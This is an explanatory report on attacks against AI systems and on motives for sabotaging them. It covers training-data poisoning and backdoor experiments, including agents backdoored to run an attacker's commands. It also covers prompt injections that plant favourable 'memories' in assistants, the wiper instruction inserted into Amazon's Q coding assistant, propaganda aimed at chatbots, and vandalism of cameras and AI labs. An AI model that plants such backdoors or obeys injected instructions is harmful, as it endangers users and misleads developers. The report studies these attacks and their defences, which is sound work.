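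Nvidia, which made the computing platform used in the test, called the scenarios hypothetical and said they contained nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said how well they work depends on how the owner sets them up.

One of the two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN found it believable but essentially the same as older attacks on computer memory. NVIDIA researchers had found 18 flaws in the software of management controllers and developed working attacks for nine. The new part was using a known kind of access to change the opinions a model expresses. Eclypsium thinks that China, Russia and the United States could all do this to a chosen user. An intruder with that much access could also steal the data or shut down the server, so the method would mainly appeal to someone who wanted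 the victim to keep trusting the model.

### Intrusions at suppliers, and what secrecy hides

Most reported intrusions in the defence sector involve AI only indirectly. The Hacker News (2026) describes hackers who spread malicious software through a fake website for a Ukrainian military AI company. Others imitated DELTA, a system that Ukrainian forces use to follow events on the battlefield. In both cases the hackers used the military technology as bait. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an intruder who used an AI hacking tool.

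Hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform, which runs software that combines radar data for air defence and tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. According to Reuters' *Hackers breach US Air Force’s flagship Cloud One platform*, they got in early in 2026 and reached the *control plane*, from which administrators manage the other programs. The Air Force discovered them only in the autumn, during an upgrade. None of the reports mentions an AI system, but intruders with that level of access might have been able to reach any model running there.

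Anonymous sources disagree about how serious the breach of the Air Force's Cloud One system was. One of Reuters' sources called it "a big deal", while the only source in Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) called it a minor nuisance that had not affected classified or mission-critical systems. The Air Force refuses to discuss the security of particular systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026). Outsiders do not know who the hackers were or whether they took anything.

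Both sides usually have reasons to hide an attack on military AI. An army whose missile hit a decoy will not want to reveal the weakness, and the army that placed the decoy will not want the enemy to retrain its software. The publicly known methods therefore tend to be those that anyone can see, such as tyres in a satellite photograph. Moore called the tyres a "classic unclassified example", which suggests that there may be classified ones.

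Besides secrecy, another obstacle is that the victim may not recognise an attack. In spring 2026, a chatbot wrongly told a US military analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and American forces came close to boarding it. There is no sign that anyone had tampered with the chatbot. But an enemy who wanted to cause a confrontation at sea could have planted the same answer, and investigators might have dismissed it as an ordinary mistake.

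## How does data poisoning work, and who has a reason to do it?

Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns from or looks up. Researchers have shown that it can cost very little and that a few hundred documents can be enough for a simple effect, but there is little sign that criminals use it much. The best-documented attempts come from companies that want AI assistants to recommend them and from propagandists who want chatbots to repeat their stories.

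### How false examples change a model

An LLM learns during training by predicting text. The training software gives it the start of a passage, such as "the usual starting dose is", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The software compares this prediction with the actual next word, then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make that word more likely. The software repeats this billions of times. Nothing in the process checks whether the passage is true, so a false dose changes the weights in the same way as a correct one.

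The effect of a false passage depends partly on how many true passages contradict it. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gives each answer as often as that answer appears in its training data. If 90 documents give the right dose of a common drug and an attacker adds 10 with the wrong dose, the model will be wrong 10% of the time. For a rare drug with only 5 true documents, 10 false ones would make it wrong two-thirds of the time. If the attacker links a made-up phrase to some behaviour, no true document will contradict the link, because none mentions the phrase. Real models do much more than count, but the example shows why obscure subjects are easier to poison than familiar ones.

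### Worse answers, false beliefs and backdoors

The crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. Someone with access to the training data for the hospital's message sorter could mark thousands of urgent messages as routine. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this label flipping and contrasts it with backdoors, which leave the model's ordinary accuracy intact. General damage mostly appeals to people who want to hurt the developer, including artists who use the Nightshade tool to alter their own images so that they damage AI models trained on them.

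Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage by training pairs of models that differed only in whether some of the text was corrupted. The damage roughly followed

Δ ≈ *C*·ε^*a*

- Δ is the relative increase in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.
- ε is the share of the training data that is poisoned.
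- *C* and *a* are numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

Simple theory predicts that *a* should be 2. A fully trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, where the ground is almost flat. A little poison moves the ball a distance proportional to ε, and the height it gains is proportional to the square of that distance, so doubling the poison would do four times the damage. In the experiments, however, *a* was not a whole number. Halder and colleagues suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the useful information in language, which makes the valley less smooth than the theory assumes. Because the damage depends on the poisoned share, an attacker needs more poison to ruin a larger dataset.

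A targeted false belief is narrower than general damage and harder to notice. The hospital assistant might answer most questions correctly but recommend a useless supplement for diabetes. A backdoor is also harder to notice than general damage, and it is narrower still because the bad behaviour appears only when the trigger is present. It may also need far less data.

### Training data, reference documents and memory

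An attacker who cannot reach the training data may still be able to poison what the model reads later, such as reference documents or web pages. Some assistants also keep a *memory*, a list of facts and preferences saved from earlier conversations.

| What the attacker corrupts | Whom it affects | When it takes effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Potentially everyone who uses the model | After the next training run, perhaps months later | Retrain or replace the model |
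| Reference documents or web pages | People whose questions lead the model to that page | As soon as the system finds the page | Correct or remove the page |
| An assistant's memory | Usually one user | From the next conversation | Delete the saved entry |

A hospital has some control over its own documents but very little over the text that a supplier used for training. According to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a clinical review, instructions planted in the documents that a tool reads are often a more pressing threat than poisoned training data. That seems right for most hospitals, since anyone who can send a message or a referral letter can plant such instructions.

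### How much false data an attacker needs

For years, most research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could do so. Several large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the web domains have expired, and anyone who buys one can decide what later downloaders receive. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images.

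The researchers bought some of these domains to count visitors, but did not use them to poison anything. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have corrupted. They then replaced 1,000 images in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misidentified a picture they had chosen 60% of the time. In a second test, replacing a similar number of images made a safety filter treat a chosen harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

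They also found a weakness in the way developers use Wikipedia. Editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on copies that Wikipedia makes on a predictable schedule. If an attacker made a false edit just before Wikipedia made a copy, the edit would remain in that copy after editors had corrected the live page.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used expired domains to poison data and found none. The closest match was a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. The search covered two datasets and ended in 2022, so it provides little evidence about what people have tried since.

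An experiment by Alber and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, tested whether poisoned training data could make a model repeat false medical claims. The team simulated an attack on the Pile, a public collection of training text, by replacing 1 million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the false text consisted of 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the lead researchers' hospital, reports that standard medical tests did not distinguish the poisoned models from clean ones.

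The $5 covers only writing the articles. The researchers put them straight into the training data, whereas an outsider would have to publish them and hope a developer collected them. A 4.8% increase is also far from control over what the model tells any particular patient.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until it saw the trigger, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size,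 even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if that share had stayed the same for every model. The third model is hypothetical.

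| Model | Training text | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.0035% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |
| Invented larger model | 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | About 312,500 |

Size would protect large models if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the training data, because few attackers could place 312,500 documents. It gives no protection if they need only a fixed number of documents, and a developer who collects more text also gives them more places to hide those documents. Souly and colleagues suggest that the extra clean text dilutes the poison, but that larger models offset this by learning from fewer examples.

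They found the same pattern in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that turns a general model into an assistant. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

However, producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to teach a model. The researchers did not test whether the main backdoor would survive the later training that commercial models go through, but further training on clean data weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result does not prove that 250 documents could make one of the largest models steal data.

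A newer experiment suggests that more complicated behaviour needs more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) trained AI agents with a backdoor that made them run an attacker's program on the user's computer. Poison made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 500,000 documents. The backdoor survived ordinary later training and worked better in larger models. When a user's request contained a trigger that could occur there naturally, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, ran the harmful command for 92.7% of requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

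These figures count a request as a success for the attacker if the agent misbehaved in any of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. With a different, rarer trigger, cutting the poison to 2,500 documents reduced the success rate from 20% to 1.4%, though this was tested in only one training run. The gibberish experiment got a much stronger result with a tenth as many documents. A 1.4% success rate might still be enough for an attacker with thousands of targets.

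### Getting the false text into the training data

Developers filter the text they find online before training on it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on someone else's web page would reach the training data. They examined 181,857 pages, simulated the comments instead of posting them on real websites, and ran them through a publicly available filtering process.

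Only 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. A program could do that, but the attacker could not choose which pages got through or know which companies had used them.

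The team also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their results suggest that the amount of poison may matter more than its share of the training text for this kind of bias too. The smallest model, trained on text that was 0.01% poison, shifted 9.5 percentage points towards the favoured company. The largest was trained on 20 times as much text, of which 0.001% was poison, so its training text contained twice as much poison in total. It shifted 11.2 points. Few ordinary documents discuss which aircraft maker is better, though, so this may not apply to subjects such as vaccines, where the training text also includes a great deal of accurate information.

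Fine-tuning removed most of the bias, cutting the shift in the largest model from 11.2 points to 2.3. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues found that backdoors remained stronger in larger models. One possible reason is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but never shows it the trigger, so the backdoor goes uncorrected. All the models in both experiments were small by commercial standards.

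### Defences

Dataset publishers can defend against the expired-domain attack by supplying a digital fingerprint of each image, which the downloading software uses to reject any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues first studied adopted fingerprints, but three newer ones appeared without them. The software also rejects images with harmless changes, such as those a website has resized. For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting long enough for editors to correct them.

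Filtering the text is harder. Developers could remove comments or look for pages whose comments suddenly change, as Graf and colleagues propose. Some developers also have an AI model rewrite their training text. In one test, this removed gibberish and other unnatural poison but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, which look like normal writing.

The other option is to check what the finished system does. Alber's team built a program that compares a model's medical statements with a database of established facts. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. For AI agents, Hu and colleagues recommend restricting what the agent can do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These safeguards don't require knowing the trigger, because the agent still has to attempt the harmful action.

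### Companies that want to be recommended

Companies have a reason to influence AI recommendations, and some already try. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant favourable instructions in the memory of people's AI assistants. Microsoft calls this *AI recommendation poisoning*.

A typical website had a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opened the visitor's assistant with a prewritten request for a summary, which also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This is a prompt injection that poisons the assistant's memory. If it worked, the assistant could favour the company weeks later, when the user had forgotten the button.

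Microsoft says every case involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. The companies worked in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Free software creates the buttons, so the cost (*c* in the payoff formula) is close to zero, and a single extra customer could cover it.

The prompts are good evidence that companies are trying this, but Microsoft did not measure how often they changed a recommendation. Its researchers looked at links in email traffic, so they would have missed buttons that nobody emailed. Results varied between assistants, and some attacks reported earlier no longer worked. Users can read their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise.

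Chinese marketers have used a different method that doesn't require the user to click anything. In March 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV showed an operator promoting an invented fitness tracker, the Apollo-9. The operator used a program to publish false reviews and rankings, and two chatbots then listed the tracker among the best, according to TechRepublic's *China Probe*. Caixin Global (2026) reports that getting the tracker recommended took little more than ten articles and a few days.

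The operator described the business as "basically poisoning" AI. But the speed suggests the chatbots found the articles in a web search, since developers rarely retrain a model within days. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) also describes companies trying to change what AI retrieves when it answers a question. The demonstration was easier than promoting a real tracker against well-known brands, because an invented product has no honest reviews to compete with.

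### Propagandists and the Pravda network

The Pravda network, the Russian-linked group of websites whose links turned up in Wikipedia, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly copies Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Hardly anyone seems to read it, and The Decoder reports that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. Publishing so much for so few readers is one reason to suspect that the articles are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, calls this "LLM grooming", though its researchers write only of "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

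In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from Britain and four times each from Switzerland, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda website, but in most of these the chatbot disputed the claim or called it unverified. Only four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

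The citations came from narrow questions about details that reputable media had not covered, such as claims about biological laboratories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is *data voids*, subjects on which a search finds few good sources. A chatbot that finds only a Pravda article may cite it, whether or not anyone meant to influence the chatbot. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation.

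Those objections to the 33% figure are serious. But the 5% figure comes from a small set of English questions asked on one day in April 2025, and the chatbots have since changed. The rate also varied by model, and Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist who wants to influence chatbots has good reason to choose subjects that nobody else has written about. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create data voids on purpose. A lack of good sources explains why the false articles surface, but it doesn't rule out that their publisher intended to influence chatbots.

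Neither test shows that the network has changed any model's weights, since chatbots can also find the articles through a web search. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the articles enter training data. This is likely for at least some of the 3.6 million pages, but articles in the training data don't necessarily change a model's answers. The evidence so far suggests that the network has tried to influence chatbots and has had some success on obscure subjects.

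### Why fraudsters and extortionists seldom use it

Fraudsters could use the Apollo-9 method to promote a fake investment or an online shop that never delivers. Caixin Global warns that manipulated AI answers could mislead investors. The fraudster would only need to publish false pages that a chatbot finds before the victim pays, without changing any model. Fraudsters can already use fake reviews and search advertising for much the same purpose, so the gain depends on how much more people trust the chatbot than those sources.

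Poisoning a system that makes automated decisions would take longer. Suppose an insurer regularly retrains its fraud detector on past claims and labels every claim it paid as honest. A dishonest clinic could submit small false claims for months, and the detector might learn to treat the pattern as normal, which would let the clinic submit larger ones. Spammers have long tried something similar with email filters. But the clinic would risk discovery many times before it made any money from the larger claims, and it would usually be easier to choose billing codes that the detector already accepts.

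Extortionists have even less reason to poison training data. Ransomware takes effect immediately, the victim is certain to notice it, and the criminal can offer a key that restores the files. Someone who poisons public web pages may wait months for a developer to collect them, and cannot target one hospital or even one company's model. Fine-tuning may also undo the poisoning.

An extortionist would also have trouble proving the attack to the victim. They could demonstrate a backdoor by revealing its trigger, but the developer could then block the trigger or search the training data for it. Unlike a ransomware gang, the extortionist has no decryption key to sell, because they cannot remove the poison from a trained model.

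Invented figures can show how these difficulties reduce the expected payment. Suppose the poison has a 50% chance of reaching a model, then a 40% chance of surviving later training, and then a 5% chance that the developer believes the threat and pays $1 million. The overall chance of payment is 1%, so the attempt is worth $10,000 on average, perhaps a year later. Stealing patient records, with a 10% chance of collecting $200,000, would be worth $20,000 on average to the same criminal, probably within weeks.

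An intruder already inside a hospital's network could avoid the delay by changing the assistant's dosing policy and demanding payment from the hospital to correct it, as in the extortion scheme with altered scans. But the hospital could restore the policy from a backup, whereas it cannot take back stolen records.

A criminal could also try to extort a hospital by falsely claiming to have poisoned its model. The hospital might struggle to rule this out, because a backdoored model can pass every normal test. The threat would take almost no effort to make, but the hospital would have little reason to pay, because it still would not know whether the model was safe.

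## Why do people manipulate or damage AI systems they oppose?

Most people who sabotage AI for a cause object to something it does to them, such as learning from their pictures, copying their websites or recording where they drive. Others want to expose a company's poor security. These attackers have embarrassed some large companies and wrecked many police cameras. But apart from one chatbot in 2016, there is little evidence that they have made a company's AI model noticeably worse.

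Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within hours of its release, users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. The company called this a coordinated attack, but nobody has shown that the users shared a cause, and many were probably hobbyists who wanted to see what they could make it say. MITRE ATLAS classifies the case as data poisoning, but Tay would also repeat a phrase on request, so some of the abuse required no learning.

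### Artists who poison their own pictures

Developers train image generators on pictures from the web, often without asking the artists. Researchers at the University of Chicago have released two free tools to help artists resist this. Glaze alters an artist's pictures so that if someone tunes a private copy of a model on 10 or 20 of them, the model has trouble learning to imitate the artist's style. Nightshade targets the general model, so a successful attack would affect everyone who uses it.

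Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) say in *Nightshade* that they were motivated by the "power asymmetry" between AI companies and the people whose work they use. An artist can post a notice asking crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) to stay away, but developers can ignore it, and the artist has no reliable way to check whether they have. Nightshade is meant to make ignoring the notice expensive for developers.

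An image generator learns what a word means from pictures whose captions contain that word. In one public collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures. Someone who wants to corrupt what a generator learns "dog" means therefore has to outweigh only the pictures of dogs rather than the whole collection.

The crude way to make a model draw cats when users ask for dogs is to publish pictures of cats with captions about dogs. Anyone who looks at them will see the mistake. Nightshade hides it by starting with a real photograph of a dog and a suitable caption. It also has a public image generator produce a typical cat. It then changes the dog photograph slightly, until the model's internal description of it resembles the description of the cat. A person still sees a dog. The software looks for the change δ that makes this sum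 as small as possible:

‖*F*(*x* + δ) − *F*(*c*)‖² + α·max(*v*(δ) − *p*, 0)

- *F* converts a picture into the list of numbers that the model works with.
- *x* is the dog photograph and *c* is the typical cat.
- *v*(δ) measures how visible the change is to a person, and *p* is the most visibility allowed.
- α sets the penalty for going over that limit.

The first term shrinks as the dog becomes more cat-like to the model. The second stays at zero unless the change becomes too obvious. A model that trains on the altered images learns to associate the word "dog" with the features of a cat. Ordinary dog photographs vary in breed, pose and background, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The poisoned ones all push the model in the same direction, so a small number can have a large effect.

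With about 50 poisoned images, the attack worked 70 to 80% of the time, and with 200 it worked more than 84% of the time. The crude method needed 500 to 1,000 images. The damage also spread to related words such as "puppy" and "husky". When the researchers poisoned 250 different words with 100 images each, the model also drew unrelated subjects badly.

These numbers are low partly because the tests were small. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch on 1 million pictures and updated three existing models with 100,000 new pictures each. The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 genuine pictures related to each subject, and the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned ones, or about 45. The existing models had first learned from an average of 986,000 pictures per subject. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, poisoning one subject in a large model trained from scratch would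 take nearly 20,000 images. Nightshade's poisoned images have to compete with genuine examples of the subject, unlike a backdoor with a made-up trigger.

Artists might still produce 20,000 altered images between them, since people downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. But if some artists altered dog images to make models draw cats and others altered them to make models draw cars, their efforts would partly cancel out, so Shan and colleagues suggest that image owners coordinate.

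A bigger problem for artists is that developers may be able to remove the distortions and train on the pictures again. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this. The program first checks whether someone has altered a picture. It has learned what alterations look like from publicly available poisoned examples, so it can then estimate the alteration and remove it. In tests it detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say*. Anyone can download Nightshade and make more examples, so the tool's popularity also helps the people who want to defeat it.

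TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security '25* (2025) concludes that such tools offer "only a false sense of protection". *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that a developer may not need a special program to defeat them. It adds that an artist gets only one chance to protect a picture, because better protection released later won't protect the copies that developers already have.

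As Shan and colleagues note, a developer who finds pictures poisoned with Nightshade and throws them away has done what the artists asked for. The artists lose only if the developer cleans the pictures and trains on them anyway. So far, the known damage is to models that the researchers trained or updated themselves, and there is no confirmed case of Nightshade harming a commercial image generator.

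### Website owners who feed crawlers bad text

Crawlers copy a website's contents and use up its capacity. Some owners respond with a *crawler trap*, a maze of automatically generated pages that link to one another. A crawler that enters it wastes time and collects nonsense. This can cost the crawler's operator money, but the website's owner also has to pay for the computing that serves the pages.

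Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, is more ambitious. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reports that the project's organisers asked website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful material, hoping that crawlers would add it to training data. The organisers say they work in AI. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes a report that one works for a major American technology company and wanted to stay anonymous "for obvious reasons".

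The same report says that Anthropic's poisoning research, by Souly and colleagues, inspired the project. That research is weak support for a plan to make models worse in general, because its 250 documents only planted a backdoor. General damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even a 0.1% share would be 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. All of them would have to get past the developer's filters, which usually remove repeated text.

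A commenter in an online discussion titled *Poison Fountain* also objected that many recent improvements in AI come from reinforcement learning and from changes in how models run, which poisoned web pages would not affect. But developers still need new web text to keep a model's knowledge current, so the project could matter more for recent subjects. Nobody has published a measurement of its effect on any model.

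Someone who only wants a chatbot to say something false can do it more quickly by publishing the false claim online. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, Google's AI was repeating it. The AI had probably found the page in a web search, as with the invented Apollo-9 fitness tracker.

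### A critic who tampered with Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025, a hacker tampered with Amazon's Q, an AI assistant for programmers. Outsiders can propose changes to its public code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the hacker submitted a proposal on 13 July and claimed to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter" in return. They added an instruction for Q to delete users' files and cloud data, and Amazon included it in its 17 July release. This was a prompt injection delivered by a supply-chain attack. TeamPCP later used similar malicious proposals to steal passwords for profit.

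The hacker claimed a different motive. In 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, the hacker said they wanted to expose Amazon's AI "security theater", meaning precautions that look good but do little. Red Hot Cyber quotes them calling the code "a wiper that purposely doesn't work". The evidence fits this account fairly well, because someone with that much access could have planted a password-stealing program instead. But a saboteur whose code had failed by accident could make the same claim.

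Amazon said the tampering had affected no customer resources, according to *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (mbgsec, 2025). People had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total doesn't show how many received the tampered version.

The harm to Amazon was mostly embarrassment. Fortune (2025) reports that the tampered version passed Amazon's checks and stayed public for two days. McLaughlin, a journalist at The Information, writes that if the hacker was testing whether Amazon would own up to the problem, Amazon failed. The hacker revealed a real weakness, but also gambled that their code would stay harmless on other people's computers. A private report to Amazon would have avoided that risk.

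### People who hide from cameras or destroy them

People who object to face recognition can try to confuse it without touching the camera. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical contest between protesters and a surveillance state. The protesters wear masks, so the state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. They switch to clothing with patterns that mislead the model, and the state trains the model to resist those patterns. They try specially printed glasses, and the state stops using face recognition and identifies the protesters by their eyes or the way they walk.

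Albert and colleagues admit that the example may seem far-fetched. They cite laboratory research on the glasses but give no example of a protester wearing them. A garment that worked against one model might also fail against another, and the wearer would not be able to tell that it had failed before the police arrived.

Attacks on number-plate cameras are much better documented. More than 5,000 American law enforcement agencies use Flock Safety cameras, whose AI records the plate, make and colour of each passing car. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) cites reports of vandalism in at least 36 states. People have sawn the cameras down, painted over them, driven into them and shot them.

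Opponents of license plate cameras object that police can look up where anyone has driven, including people they don't suspect of any crime. Some officers have used the cameras to stalk former partners, and a Texas sheriff's office used them to track a woman who may have had an abortion. The cameras also make mistakes. In 2024, a California police department found that 71% of the alerts it received involved misread plates.

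Some attackers are open about what they do. Miami New Times' *Photos* reports that a congressional candidate in Tennessee admitted shooting four cameras. A man in New Mexico, arrested on suspicion of destroying 13 cameras, said he would "absolutely" continue. A police bulletin obtained by 404 Media describes someone who posts daily videos of himself disabling cameras "until they're all gone". Heimerman, interviewed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), says people who act this way "no longer feel like they're being heard".

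Destroying Flock's cameras can seriously affect a town while barely affecting the company. Someone cut down all eight cameras in Winona, Minnesota, causing about $24,000 of damage, according to BGR's *This Town Had $24,000 Worth Of Flock Cameras Disappear Overnight*. The town lost its whole network for a while. But destroying 1,000 cameras at $3,000 each would cause $3 million of damage and remove less than 1% of the roughly 130,000 AI plate readers on American streets. Flock is worth $8.4 billion, according to Miami New Times, and offers police a plan that replaces vandalised cameras at no extra charge.

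Other people attacked AI companies' buildings and vehicles in 2026, much as protesters had attacked computer centres since 1969. In September, about ten people smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, according to Global News' *10 people suspected of vandalism at AI institute in Montreal*. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, reports graffiti reading "burn the data centers" and damage to a second AI company nearby. In Denver, police think one man has thrown eggs at Waymo's driverless taxis about 30 times, according to Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*. International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo* describes a man who tore parts off a taxi in Los Angeles for no known reason. The most serious violence was against people. In April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of an Indianapolis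 councillor who supported a data centre, while he and his eight-year-old son slept, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Four days later, an attacker threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), which summarises a think tank's study, reports that neither attack killed anyone and that the researchers found no coordinated campaign. Stop AI, a group that wants to halt AI development, condemned the violence, according to The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*.

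### Can sabotage be justified?

Albert and colleagues argue that some attacks on AI are desirable. Security specialists tend to call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker, but that person may be a pro-democracy protester. A face recognition system cannot distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so making it harder to fool makes it harder for both to escape. This matters most when people had no say in whether the system is used and cannot opt out. Clearview AI, for instance, built its face recognition from pictures on the internet, and anyone who wanted to opt out had to send it a picture of their government identification.

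Some attacks on AI systems could help people. A photographer could alter pictures of a protest so that software fails to find the faces. Someone could probe a face recognition model to learn whether its training data included their photograph, which might help them sue. Extracting a lender's model could reveal whether it takes race or gender into account. Comiter writes that attacks on AI can also protect people whose own government uses AI to oppress them.

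These acts are easier to justify than cutting down a camera, because they protect or inform someone without breaking the system for everyone else. Albert and colleagues mostly advise the companies that sell and secure AI. They want those companies to refuse to strengthen a system against protesters if an authoritarian government is using it.

Sabotage can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In January, a man punched the windows of a Waymo in San Francisco for about six minutes and shouted at the three passengers for "giving money to a robot", according to SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026). The car would not drive away while he stood so close. Destroying cameras can hurt people too. Flock's chief executive claims that the system helped detect more than 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen vehicles in July 2026, according to CBS News' *Fort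 Lauderdale police searching for suspects who vandalized controversial $3,000 Flock cameras*. He has an obvious interest in reporting high numbers, and police might have found many of them anyway. But if the cameras help find even a few missing people who would otherwise die, destroying them puts lives at risk.

Poisoning training data is even less selective. If Nightshade worked on a commercial model, it would spoil pictures for users who had never copied anyone's art. If false text from Poison Fountain reached the model behind a hospital assistant, a patient could get bad advice. A supporter could argue, perhaps fairly, that the developer is to blame for training on material without permission, but the patient would still be at risk.

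Another objection is that sabotage gives power to whoever has the means, whether or not their cause is good. One person with a saw can cut down cameras that a town voted for. Powerful people and organizations can use the same methods, often more effectively. Shan and colleagues suggest that Disney might poison its pictures of Cinderella. A studio with thousands of pictures of one character would have a much better chance of corrupting a model than a painter with fifty pictures of different subjects. The Pravda network's operators could also say that they are resisting biased Western AI.

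Supporters of sabotage can answer that power is already unequal. Albert and colleagues cite the researcher Meredith Whittaker's view that employers, landlords and police usually use face recognition on people with less power than themselves. If those people may never interfere with it, only the owners decide how it is used. This is a good argument for letting people protect themselves, but a saboteur may still choose the wrong target.

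The best argument against destroying cameras in the United States is probably that opponents have lawful alternatives. At least 100 cities have switched off their plate readers or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies, according to Anderson, and more than 25,000 people registered for a week of protests and classes in August. Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, blocks his local camera with a sign on a long pole, without damaging anything. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he says. Flock has also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. The vandalism may have added to the pressure, but it happened at the same time as the lawful protests, so their effects are hard to separate.

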